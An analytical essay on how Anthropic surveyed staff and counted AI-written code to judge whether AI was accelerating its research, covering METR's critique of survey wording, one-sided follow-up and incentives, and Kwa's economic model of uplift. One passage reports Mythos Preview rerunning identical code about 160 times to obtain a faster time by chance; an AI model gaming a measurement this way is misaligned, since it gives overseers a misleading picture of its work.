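Anthropic changed the survey just as it began to depend on the results. It deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because it reasoned that heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate and so give a distorted picture of the company. Anthropic also acknowledged the drawback that people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do.

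Anthropic also changed the question from whether the model could already automate a junior researcher to whether better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent) would more likely than not make it a drop-in replacement within three months. The new question is more cautious, because a model can become more useful after release without further training. Anthropic went back to five people whose first answers were more favorable to the model, and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model would meet this bar.

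Anthropic dropped the two conditions from 2025 and set no rule-out level in advance, which left more room for judgment when the survey mattered most. It said only that it would expect many positive answers, across most or all of its research areas, if a model had crossed the threshold.

The median gain was 100% again, while the mean fell to 152%. Anthropic attributes the more modest results to the smaller share of "superusers". With only 16 people, one answer can also change the mean substantially. Excluding the person who reported 700% would lower it to about 115%. Asking the same people about successive models gave a more useful comparison. None of them considered the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 larger than the one from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

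The percentages gave little evidence of whether the model could replace anyone, but the written comments were more relevant. Several respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level research, and with some help it sometimes finished a week's worth of such work in less than a day. But it struggled to manage an ambiguous week-long task on its own, weigh the organization's priorities, and revise a plan when it learned something new.

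Apart from the survey, Anthropic took a preliminary look at how its staff used Claude Code and found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. It still called the case for a rule-out more tenuous than for any earlier model.

### Two surveys about Mythos Preview

The entry-level threshold was no longer in effect by April, but Anthropic still asked 18 people about entry-level replacement when it assessed Mythos Preview. One thought the model already qualified as an entry-level replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on its scaffolding.

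Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with respondents to discuss their answers, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it did not follow up. The result is therefore not comparable to the "none of 16" it had reported in February. Before the follow-ups, five of 16 had given such answers about Opus 4.6, nearly the same share as the five of 18 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was much stronger, so the question doesn't seem very sensitive to differences in capability, at least with so few respondents.

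The determination now rested mainly on the judgment of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the policy, rather than on the survey. The officer concluded from talking to employees and watching their work that the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. To make this judgment easier to follow, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview had finished optimizing some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a faster time by chance.

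Anthropic also began measuring progress by combining many benchmarks into one capability score and comparing its best models' recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the recent period began. Taken alone, that looked like a possible doubling, so Anthropic had to argue that AI had not caused the speedup.

In a separate survey, technical staff estimated their productivity uplift from Mythos Preview relative to having no AI at all. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". Anthropic argued that this uplift would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of 2, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In 2025, a high productivity estimate could have counted against a rule-out, but here Anthropic used the estimate as an input to a calculation,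 and the conclusion depended at least as much on that calculation as on the survey.

Anthropic's other arguments also relied on staff testimony. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said AI had not helped them much. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the advances are confidential. It gave outside reviewers more detail. People who make a discovery may underestimate how much a tool helped, just as enthusiastic users may overestimate it.

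In the first weeks of internal use, employees said several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic checked these claims and each time found a real contribution that was smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it concentrated on positive claims, so it could find exaggeration but was unlikely to find contributions that nobody had noticed.

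Anthropic's last argument was that earlier models had helped to build Mythos Preview, so even if AI had caused the recent acceleration, Mythos Preview would not be responsible. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's essay on the fourfold figure, thinks this reasoning is backward, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce more. He considers this a minor to moderate problem with the card, but the objection seems right to me for a threshold that Anthropic meant as an early warning.

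### Why the figures are not a time series

Anthropic changed too much between the surveys for their averages to be comparable. The averages were 3.2× for Opus 4.5, 2.5× for Opus 4.6 and 4× for Mythos Preview, but they don't show that Opus 4.6 helped less than its predecessor or that Mythos Preview helped about 1.6 times as much as Opus 4.6.

Anthropic first surveyed mostly heavy users, then a broader group, and then an unstated number of technical staff. It also specified a baseline of no AI assistance for Mythos Preview. In the earlier cards, it reported gains from using the model without stating a baseline, so some respondents may have compared it with an older Claude.

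Anthropic also changed the kind of average it reported, from an arithmetic mean for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to a geometric mean for Mythos Preview. If four people answer 1.5×, 2×, 4× and 20×, their arithmetic mean is 6.9×. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of the four answers multiplied together, is 3.9×, and their median is 3×. A geometric mean is a sensible choice for multipliers because one huge answer raises it less. But when answers vary, it is always lower than the arithmetic mean, so the geometric mean for Opus 4.6 would have been below 2.5×. Using the same kind of average for both models would make the jump to Mythos Preview look even bigger, but the surveys would still cover different groups of people.

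The 2025 conditions can't settle how to interpret the 4× figure either. Anthropic had required a median below 3×, and a geometric mean of about 4× suggests that the Mythos Preview median may have been higher than that. But Anthropic did not publish the median in the Mythos Preview card, and it had written the condition for the entry-level threshold, which no longer existed.

### What the fourfold figure meant

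Greenblatt's main complaint was that Anthropic had published a dramatic number without saying what it measured or whether the company believed it. The card didn't give the wording of the question or say how long people spent answering it. Anthropic added that it took the result seriously and called it "consistent with our own internal experience of the model". This could mean that the company endorsed a fourfold uplift or only that its staff found the model very useful.

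Greenblatt thought the most straightforward reading was a serial labor acceleration of 4, which would cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely and guessed about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, with low confidence in both numbers, and expected well-informed Anthropic employees to put the acceleration closer to 1.5 than to 4.

The difference matters a great deal for forecasts. If Greenblatt came to believe in a true fourfold acceleration, the median forecast for AI that automates coding would move from four years away to about 1.3. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already much more capable than it seemed, and less from expecting faster progress afterward. (Greenblatt also disputes Anthropic's conversion of the 4× into overall progress.)

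Anthropic had not made Mythos Preview generally available, and Greenblatt considered the staff survey almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model was speeding up research. Greenblatt asks Anthropic to publish the exact question, to disclose when a survey was low-effort, and to give its own estimate for a precisely defined quantity. He also asks for the views of named leaders such as Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Ideally, he argues, a third party would run the surveys and interviews, using the same method at every AI company.

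Anthropic answered part of this in its card for Claude Opus 4.7, which gave more detail on the Mythos Preview survey and how Anthropic interpreted the results. Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure. Mowshowitz points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the extended survey in that card is about Mythos Preview, so its results should not be read as a measure of uplift from Opus 4.7. Mowshowitz also calls the gap between the answers "already here" and "likely within 3 months" extreme, and says Anthropic treated Opus 4.7 as functionally the same as Opus 4.6 on autonomy.

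### Amodei's estimate of 15% to 20%

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on February 13, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that coding models were providing a "total factor speed up" of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. His estimate was much lower than the median gain of 100% in the Opus 4.6 survey, which Anthropic published the same month.

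Both estimates can be right if they describe different things. Amodei's phrase resembles the economists' term "total factor productivity", which relates output to all inputs, including equipment and labor. The staff were estimating their own productivity. If AI doubled the speed of a third of the work that sets the company's pace and didn't affect the rest, that work as a whole would go 1.2 times as fast, the top of Amodei's range.

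They could also differ because the staff overestimated their gains, or because Amodei's guess was too low. He offered the guess tentatively and did not describe a measurement to support it. Still, he was a senior leader who knew the company well, and he did not equate large individual gains with a comparable overall speed-up.

Amodei's estimate can't be compared directly with the fourfold figure, because Anthropic made the first early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use only on February 24. A rise from 1.2× to 4× in two months would have been extraordinary if both numbers measured the same thing. It is much more likely that they measure different quantities.

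### Later models in 2026

For several later models, Anthropic could rely on a comparison with a stronger model. If the stronger model is below a capability threshold, the weaker one should be too, so a new survey adds little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concludes that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Sonnet 5 in June, and in July it found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5.

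The comparison leaves the same problem for the strongest model, and it doesn't measure whether progress across the company has doubled. To assess that, Anthropic surveyed its staff again in October 2026, through polls on Slack shortly before it declared the threshold met.

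## Incentives and framing when a developer surveys its own staff

For the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic wrote the questions, chose the 16 people who answered them, decided whose answers to follow up on and summarized the results. It also had a stake in the outcome. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is unusually well informed for an outside review because Anthropic shared the questions and an account of its follow-up with respondents. METR found an error in the published result and several features that might have led staff to understate the model's abilities. It saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

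### How five answers became none

Anthropic asked the 16 respondents whether modest improvements could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an "L4", its grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months. It reported that 11 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already replace an L4.

Several of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it barely raised their own productivity. Anthropic contacted all five directly, but not the other 11. It reported that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

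Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then stated that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold. Its summary of the survey omits the five original answers, which the model's system card includes. The statement was also inaccurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that it would be accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one hadn't answered.

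METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, so it wrote an original review of the risk report as it stood in April and an updated review that assumed the correction. METR published both and recommends the original. Someone who read only the updated review's main findings would not learn that Anthropic had miscounted.

Anthropic's summary also dropped the word "modest". An employee would have answered "unlikely" if they thought three months of ambitious engineering could make the model a replacement but modest improvements could not. The risk report would have counted that person as rejecting both possibilities. Such people may well have been in the sample, since the system card mentions respondents who thought Opus 4.6 would qualify with sufficiently powerful scaffolding.

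### What a "no" could mean

The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would look the same whether all 16 respondents put the chance at 45% or at 1%. A 50% cutoff makes some sense for deciding whether a model has probably crossed a threshold. But the risk report used the survey to help show that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low", and experts who saw a 45% chance of entry-level replacement within three months would be poor support for that.

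The small number of respondents also limits the result. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 15 who answered were sincere, up to about 18% of its technical staff could have held the opposite view (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Some answers drew on experience with versions of the model that Anthropic was still training. METR was especially doubtful that people who had spent little time with a model could judge how much more it could do with better tools.

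METR's broadest objection was to what Anthropic chose to ask. METR argues that progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, even if people still set the research direction. A survey about replacing researchers could miss this speedup, however carefully Anthropic worded it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It cited its own tests, further information from Anthropic (including examples of the model's mistakes), and months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any risky field of science. Anthropic could not have relied on those months of use when it made the determination in February, because they came after the release. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, responded "Yikes" to the use of an employee survey at that point, but also judged that every other company's system was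 worse.

### The title, the opening and the label

Anthropic called the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 was the next tier of the company's safety levels. A bolded statement at the top described the survey as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", so respondents knew which decision their answers would inform. METR thought the title and statement might make some employees more likely to give answers that ruled out ASL-4, though it did not object to telling them the survey's purpose.

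The replacement question was in a table whose label asked about capabilities of an L4 "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR worried that this could anchor people toward understating the model. The label seems more likely to bias answers than the opening statement, which mentions both possible outcomes. Anyone who thought the model wouldn't fall short had to reject the label's premise before answering.

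Nobody has measured whether the wording changed any answers. Anthropic could find out by randomly giving half the respondents a neutral version, but 16 respondents would be too few. If nobody in one group of eight thought the model met the threshold and four in the other group did, the difference would still not be statistically significant at the 5% level. Anthropic's March 2026 survey about Mythos Preview was larger, with 130 respondents, according to The Decoder. With 65 people per version, a difference between 20% and 40% would probably be statistically significant.

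### Why one-sided follow-up lowers the count

People misread questions, so checking surprising answers is reasonable. The trouble comes from checking only the answers that point one way.

Suppose that 3 of 16 employees believe a model meets a threshold and 13 believe it doesn't, and that each has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving the opposite answer. On average, 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 of the three will say "met", and so will 13 × 0.2 = 2.6 of the others. The survey will therefore initially get about five "met" answers, slightly more than half of them mistakes.

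The company now talks to everyone who said "met" and learns each person's real view. This removes the 2.6 false answers and leaves 2.4 correct ones. But on average 0.6 of the three people who think the model meets the threshold said "not met" by mistake, and nobody asks them again. If the company had talked to all 16 people, it would have found all three.

| Stage | "Met" from the 3 who believe it | "Met" from the 13 who don't | Total |
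| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answers | 2.4 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| After rechecking only "met" answers | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| After rechecking everyone | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The one-sided check still improves on the first answers in this example, since 2.4 is closer to the truth than 5. But it can correct mistakes in only one direction, so the final count is too low on average whenever anyone truly thinks the model meets the threshold. If nobody does, the check gives the correct count of zero.

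If three respondents had really thought the model qualified, this kind of bias alone is unlikely to have produced Anthropic's result. All three would have had to give the wrong answer at first, which has a 0.8% chance (0.2³). The survey could more easily have missed a single such respondent, since the chance of one wrong answer is 20%.

Pressure during the conversations could distort the count much more. If each person who sincerely answered "met" had a 50% chance of backing down when a colleague questioned them, the expected count would fall from 2.4 to 1.2, and the chance of a zero count would rise from 0.8% to about 22%. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to imply low risk in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think this had happened to a strong degree with Opus 4.6, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations from Anthropic.

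The 20% error rate is hypothetical, and real mistakes may not be equally common in both directions. Anthropic found that some people had assumed an easier threshold than it intended. That misunderstanding produces false "met" answers and few false "not met" answers. If most mistakes were of this kind, not following up with the other 11 people did little harm. But the question may have confused as many as five of the 16 people, which was a good reason to check whether it had confused any of the others.

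### What the company stands to gain

A developer usually has a reason to prefer finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, because crossing one brings duties that take money or time. For Opus 4.6, the entry-level threshold carried little extra expense or work. It required a security standard that Anthropic already applied, and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had promised a few months earlier to write such a case for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

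Promising to take the precautions whatever the survey finds is a good remedy, because the company then has less to gain from a favorable result. This works less well as precautions become more expensive. The next threshold, for dramatic acceleration, called for security strong enough to stop states from stealing the model, which a company would be much less willing to adopt before it had to.

Developers have a commercial incentive to report high productivity gains. Anthropic sells coding agents, and it is strong advertising for them when its own engineers report getting several times as much done. Investors may also value a company more highly if they think its research is speeding up.

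These incentives don't cancel out, because they affect different questions. A company that sells AI benefits most from finding that its models make staff far more productive and that no threshold has been crossed. Anthropic reported both for Opus 4.6 in February and for Mythos Preview in April. The two findings can both be true, so reporting them together doesn't prove bias. But a company's willingness to publish a high uplift figure shouldn't reassure anyone about its conclusion that no threshold has been crossed.

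A developer also has incentives to declare a threshold crossed. Doing so can make the company look careful or its technology look powerful, and it can lend weight to the company's calls for regulation.

Anthropic has qualified its own evidence of large gains rather than simply hyping it. The Decoder reports that the company thought the true gain from Mythos Preview was somewhat below the fourfold median in its own survey, and cited METR's finding that developers overestimate such gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that its figure for code output overstates the gain in productivity, and adds that the company doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. These admissions also partly serve Anthropic's interest, because a lower uplift makes it easier to argue that progress has not doubled. METR's review is stronger evidence of openness, because Anthropic could have vetoed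 publication but let the criticism appear without redactions.

A company can also shape what outsiders believe by deciding how much of its uncertainty to publish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic publicly described its acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same report added that it might plausibly exceed 2. METR, which read both versions, thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The public statement may have matched the company's best guess, but readers couldn't tell how uncertain that guess was.

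### What employees stand to gain

Employees of AI companies often own shares or options, so they share the company's interest in strong sales and perhaps in avoiding costly duties. An employee thinking about the share price might therefore give a higher uplift estimate and say the model is further from replacing a researcher. Whether anyone does this is unknown. One answer among 16 or 130 has little effect on a company's value, so equity probably influences answers less through calculation than by inclining employees to think well of their employer.

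Pride could bias survey answers in either direction. Staff who helped train a model may overrate it, but they may also look harder for its faults when asked whether it could do a researcher's job, because that job is close to their own.

The effect of safety concerns on survey answers is just as hard to predict. An employee who wants stronger safeguards might say that the model meets the threshold in order to trigger them. Another with the same worries might hold back from saying so, for fear that colleagues would ignore the next warning if this one proved false. Telling respondents what the survey is for, as Anthropic did, makes all of these strategies easier.

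The people running the Opus 4.6 survey must have been able to see who gave which answer, since they contacted the five respondents who thought the model might qualify. Only those five had to explain their answers to a colleague, which takes time even when the conversation is friendly. Staff who notice this may learn that answering "unlikely" avoids further questions, and this could affect later surveys without anyone intending it.

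The people who judged the results were also employees. An internal team compiled the evidence on the model's abilities, a second team criticized it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. The second team may catch weak reasoning, but its members may share many of the first team's incentives.

### Demonstrated and possible bias

METR rated each problem it found by how much doubt the problem cast on the claim in question. None was serious enough to change METR's view of the risk, given the other evidence it had.

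| Feature of the survey | METR's rating | Effect on the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing answer counted as a "no" | Significant | Raised the published number of "no" answers from 15 to 16 |
| Lowest option of "below 50%" | Significant | Concealed how unlikely staff thought replacement was |
| "Modest" missing from the summary | Minor | Made staff appear to reject a broader claim than they had |
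| Only five people rechecked | Minor | Could lower the count but not raise it; size unknown |
| Title, opening statement and table label | Minor | Unknown |
| Sixteen respondents | Minor | Left a wide margin of error |

The only demonstrated distortions are the missing answer and the missing word. Both occurred in the reporting rather than in what staff said, and both made the case for a rule-out look stronger. Two small errors are too few to show a motive, and carelessness would explain them equally well. The 50% cutoff and the small sample made the survey less informative but did not necessarily bias it.

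The wording and the follow-up may have affected the answers. Equity, pride and fear of speaking up may have too, but the case for these is weaker still because it rests on general reasoning about people in such positions, not on anything METR found in this survey. Listing every conceivable incentive can make any survey look worthless, so a better test is whether a bias large enough to reverse the conclusion is plausible. For Opus 4.6, a moderate bias could have hidden one or two dissenters among the 16, but only a very large one could have hidden a majority.

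### Better ways to run the survey

METR recommends neutral wording and an answer option that means something close to "very low", such as a chance below 1%. Alternatively, respondents could give any percentage. Percentages would show whether staff are nearly certain or closely divided, and whether their confidence changes from one model to the next. If staff give a 10% chance that a model will be able to replace a junior researcher within three months, the company can later test the forecasts by trying to build such a replacement. But asking for an exact number doesn't make people better at estimating it, and METR doubts that staff are well calibrated about AI's effect on their work.

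A company can limit its discretion by fixing the analysis before it sees any answers. The plan would specify who takes part, how to treat missing answers, which average to report, whose answers to follow up on, and what result would count against a rule-out. For Opus 4.6, this would have settled how to count the person who never answered. It could also have required Anthropic to recheck inconsistent answers in both directions, such as those from anyone who thought the model could manage week-long projects alone but answered "unlikely". Publishing the results from before and after the follow-up would let readers see how much they changed.

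In the first answers about Opus 4.6, five of 16 people (31%) were favorable to the model, and the median gain was 2×. These results would have met both of Anthropic's 2025 conditions for ruling out the threshold, which were a favorable share under half and a median gain under 3×. Under those rules, Anthropic could have done so without the one-sided follow-up, but the rules would also have let a company disregard nearly a third of its respondents.

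METR suggests surveying managers, which would suit the replacement question because those who hire junior researchers can say whether they would leave a post empty and use the model instead. However, managers may own more equity than junior staff, feel more responsible for the company's plans, and see fewer of the model's daily failures. Surveying both groups and publishing their answers separately would show whether they disagree, though not which group is right.

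Hiring an outside surveyor addresses more of these problems at once. An outsider could keep names from the employer, recheck everyone's answers without involving a colleague, and ask the same questions at several companies. Redwood Research has called for surveys of this kind, and METR would like its own questionnaire repeated inside the major developers. Working with several of them at once is feasible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies.

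Outsiders still depend on the company for access. METR acknowledges that AI developers have given it access to models and tokens (the units companies use to measure model usage), which it uses for research, engineering and evaluations. A surveyor that expects to need access again has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer. For the May review, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether. METR said it wanted to limit companies to redacting sensitive details.

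The terms were better by the autumn, when METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team read employee surveys and interviewed roughly 15 staff members. METR could therefore question people directly instead of relying on the company's summaries. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers couldn't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

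Who orders a review also matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can ask for an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not asked for one for the August 2026 report and thinks it should at least do so for the next. A reviewer who answered to the trust would have less reason to please management, although management would still control the data.

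METR also advised Anthropic to collect evidence besides surveys, such as its spending on different research inputs and changes in how efficiently its algorithms use computing power. This evidence can mislead too, but it doesn't depend on how employees read a question or feel about the answer.

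## How much code AI writes and what that shows

AI companies also publish how much code their models write. The best-known counts are in Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published on June 4, 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In the second quarter, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines per day as before 2025.

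The 80% figure is very weak evidence about productivity. The eightfold increase is more informative, and METR's Thomas Kwa used it to argue that coding agents alone probably more than double what an Anthropic researcher gets done. His argument depends on assumptions about the code that only Anthropic could check.

### What companies report

| Whose code | When | AI's share | What the figure covers |
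| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | October 2024 | 25% | New code |
| Google | Fall 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic, leaders' estimate | By June 2026 | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments |
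| 1,149 technology professionals | 2025 | 42% | Code that respondents thought AI had generated or "significantly assisted" |

The Google series comes from The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The last row comes from a survey by the code-quality company Sonar, which EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites alongside Google's figure. Sonar's respondents reported a much lower share than Google or Anthropic, even though Sonar's definition also includes code that AI only helped with.

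Companies also set targets for how many engineers use AI heavily, which can be mistaken for targets for the share of code AI writes. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) describes Meta as aiming for levels similar to Google's, but Meta's target was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If the other engineers used no AI and everyone committed the same amount, Meta could meet that target with AI involved in only about half of its code (0.65 × 0.75 ≈ 0.49).

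### How to count an author

A company has to decide whether to count characters, lines or whole changes, and whether to include code that never reaches a product. It also needs a rule for mixed authorship. If an engineer accepts ten lines from a model and rewrites four, the AI's share could be counted as 60% or 100%. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Google's wording as "approved by engineers", which doesn't settle such cases.

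Anthropic explains in a footnote to the essay that the figure of more than 80% is the share of lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude. Because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines automatically, people wrote less than 20% by hand. The leaders' estimate of 90% or more also covers scripts and experimental code, much of which never gets merged.

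Together, Anthropic's two figures suggest that the 80% is indeed conservative. If each engineer merges eight times as many lines as before and Claude wrote 80% of them, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge. Engineers who delegate most of their coding are unlikely to type more than they did in 2024, so most of the untraced 20% probably came from Claude or other software.

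The definition also affects how well Dario Amodei's best-known forecast has held up. In March 2025, he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The six-month deadline passed in September 2025, around the time Google reported 50%. Even at Anthropic, the traceable share had still reached only "more than 80%" in May 2026. The leaders' broader estimate reaches 90%, but it covers one company that builds coding agents, whereas Amodei's forecast was about code in general.

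The forecast was too early for the industry, but it was closer than a forecast of slow change would have been, because Claude's share of the code at Anthropic rose from the low single digits to over 80% in about 15 months. That share is weak evidence of how much faster anyone worked. By Kwa's reading, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, yet in February 2026 Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding up the company's work by only 15% to 20% overall.

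### High shares with small gains

Suppose a programmer spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing 1,000 lines by hand. She switches to an agent that writes all 1,000 lines, but she needs 18 hours to describe the work, wait, review the code and fix mistakes. AI's share of her code has gone from zero to 100%, while the same week's work takes 38 hours instead of 40, a productivity gain of about 5%. If those tasks took 24 hours, she would be slower than before, and AI's share would still be 100%.

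AI's share of code can also rise without AI replacing any human work. If a programmer still writes 1,000 lines by hand while an agent adds 9,000 lines of unused dashboards, AI's share is 90%.

Once AI writes nearly all of a company's code, the percentage can barely register further improvement. A company at 95% can add at most five points, even if its next model doubles everyone's output. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, seems to have reached a similar view. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that he said in October that the percentage had lost its relevance and that Google now tracks productivity and quality. In April, Pichai had already said that Google finished a complex code migration six times as fast as it could have a year earlier. But a company choosing a single project to announce will probably pick one that went well.

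### Eight times as much code

Code volume per person has no upper limit, so it can keep rising after AI's share of the code has levelled off. By Anthropic's count, volume per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. Kwa reads the later values as 2.5 times that baseline in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Anthropic variously describes the baseline as 2021 to 2025, 2021 to 2024, and 2024 alone. The last two are nearly equivalent because output was flat over those years. The first includes 2025, when output was already rising, so it is probably loose wording. Fortune (2026) reported the comparison as "before 2025", which fits the numbers.

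Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. A similar surge has occurred outside the company. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2025 and was on pace for roughly 14 billion a year by mid-2026, according to the essay. Some of that growth may come from new users, but few people would claim that the world now makes 14 times as much software progress.

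The code has not obviously become worse. Many of Anthropic's staff believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026, though not all agree. Anthropic also acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck now that people submit so much code, so some of the time saved writing code goes into checking it.

### Kwa's inference

In July 2026, Kwa modelled what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree with the model's assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

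Kwa uses "researcher uplift" to mean serial labor acceleration, which is how much all work would have to speed up to give the same benefit as AI. The model doesn't include a chip shortage, so a researcher who works twice as fast produces twice as much, and serial labor acceleration equals value uplift.

Kwa starts with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

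*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*)

*Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, and *N* is the amount of everything else, such as reading, planning and interpreting results. The exponent *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code grows by a factor of *M* and the other work stays the same, then research output grows by

*U* = *M*^*β*

Kwa sets *β* at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable. With *M* = 8, an eightfold increase in code multiplies research output by 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83. Eightfold growth is three doublings, each of which multiplies research output by about 1.41.

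The formula assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding, but they might not. If code is of little use without more ideas to test, code and other work are complements, and researchers with fast AI should spend less time on code and more on ideas. Researchers should code more if the two are substitutes, meaning that running many quick experiments can replace careful thought about which one to run.

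Whether coding and other research work are complements or substitutes has little effect on the estimated acceleration of research, because the eightfold growth in code is already known. If they are complements, researchers have cut their coding hours, so they must be producing code more than eight times as fast, and they have much more time for other work. If they are substitutes, researchers have nearly doubled their coding hours, so a smaller speed-up per hour explains the same growth. The larger speed-up under complements is roughly offset because the extra code adds less to research than it would under substitutes.

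| Relationship between code and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complements (*σ* = 0.5) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Cobb-Douglas (*σ* = 1) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Substitutes (*σ* = 2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

*σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. The near-perfect agreement is partly luck. Kwa shows that the first-order effect of *σ* disappears when code has grown by a factor of *e*² ≈ 7.4, which is close to 8. For other growth factors the effect is larger but still modest. If the true factor were 4.4, the same equations would give 2.2 for the complements in the table and just under 2.0 for the substitutes.

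Kwa also argues that the data rule out coding and other research work being very strong complements. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work to be useful, even instant coding would only let researchers spend their whole week on the other half of the job. They could then do twice as much of that work and use twice as much code, not eight times as much. This argument assumes that people write only code that is worth their time. Someone who believes ideas are the bottleneck could accept the same data and conclude that much of the new code is waste.

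In a more realistic version, AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. If coding time before AI was evenly split between the two, eightfold growth would mean that low-stakes code is written 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. More of the extra lines are then less valuable, low-stakes code, so the uplift falls to 2.49. The uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the splits Kwa finds plausible.

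All of these results assume that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic's March 2026 poll, which asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless, gave a median of about 4. With eightfold code, the formula gives 4 only if AI also doubles the speed of the other work, or if coding took up two thirds of research time before AI.

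### Longer code and less useful code

Kwa's estimate falls quickly if a line of code now does less than it used to. METR's first trial provides some evidence on this. Kwa compared changes made with and without AI by the ten developers who had completed both kinds, and estimated that they added 1.83 times as many lines per change when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy". Part of the difference could be extra tests or features rather than padding. The trial also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its contemporaries, so Anthropic's current figure could be quite different.

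If Claude's code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same function, then useful code has grown by a factor of 8 / 1.83 ≈ 4.4, and the researcher uplift is √4.4 ≈ 2.1. Distinguishing low-stakes from high-stakes code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

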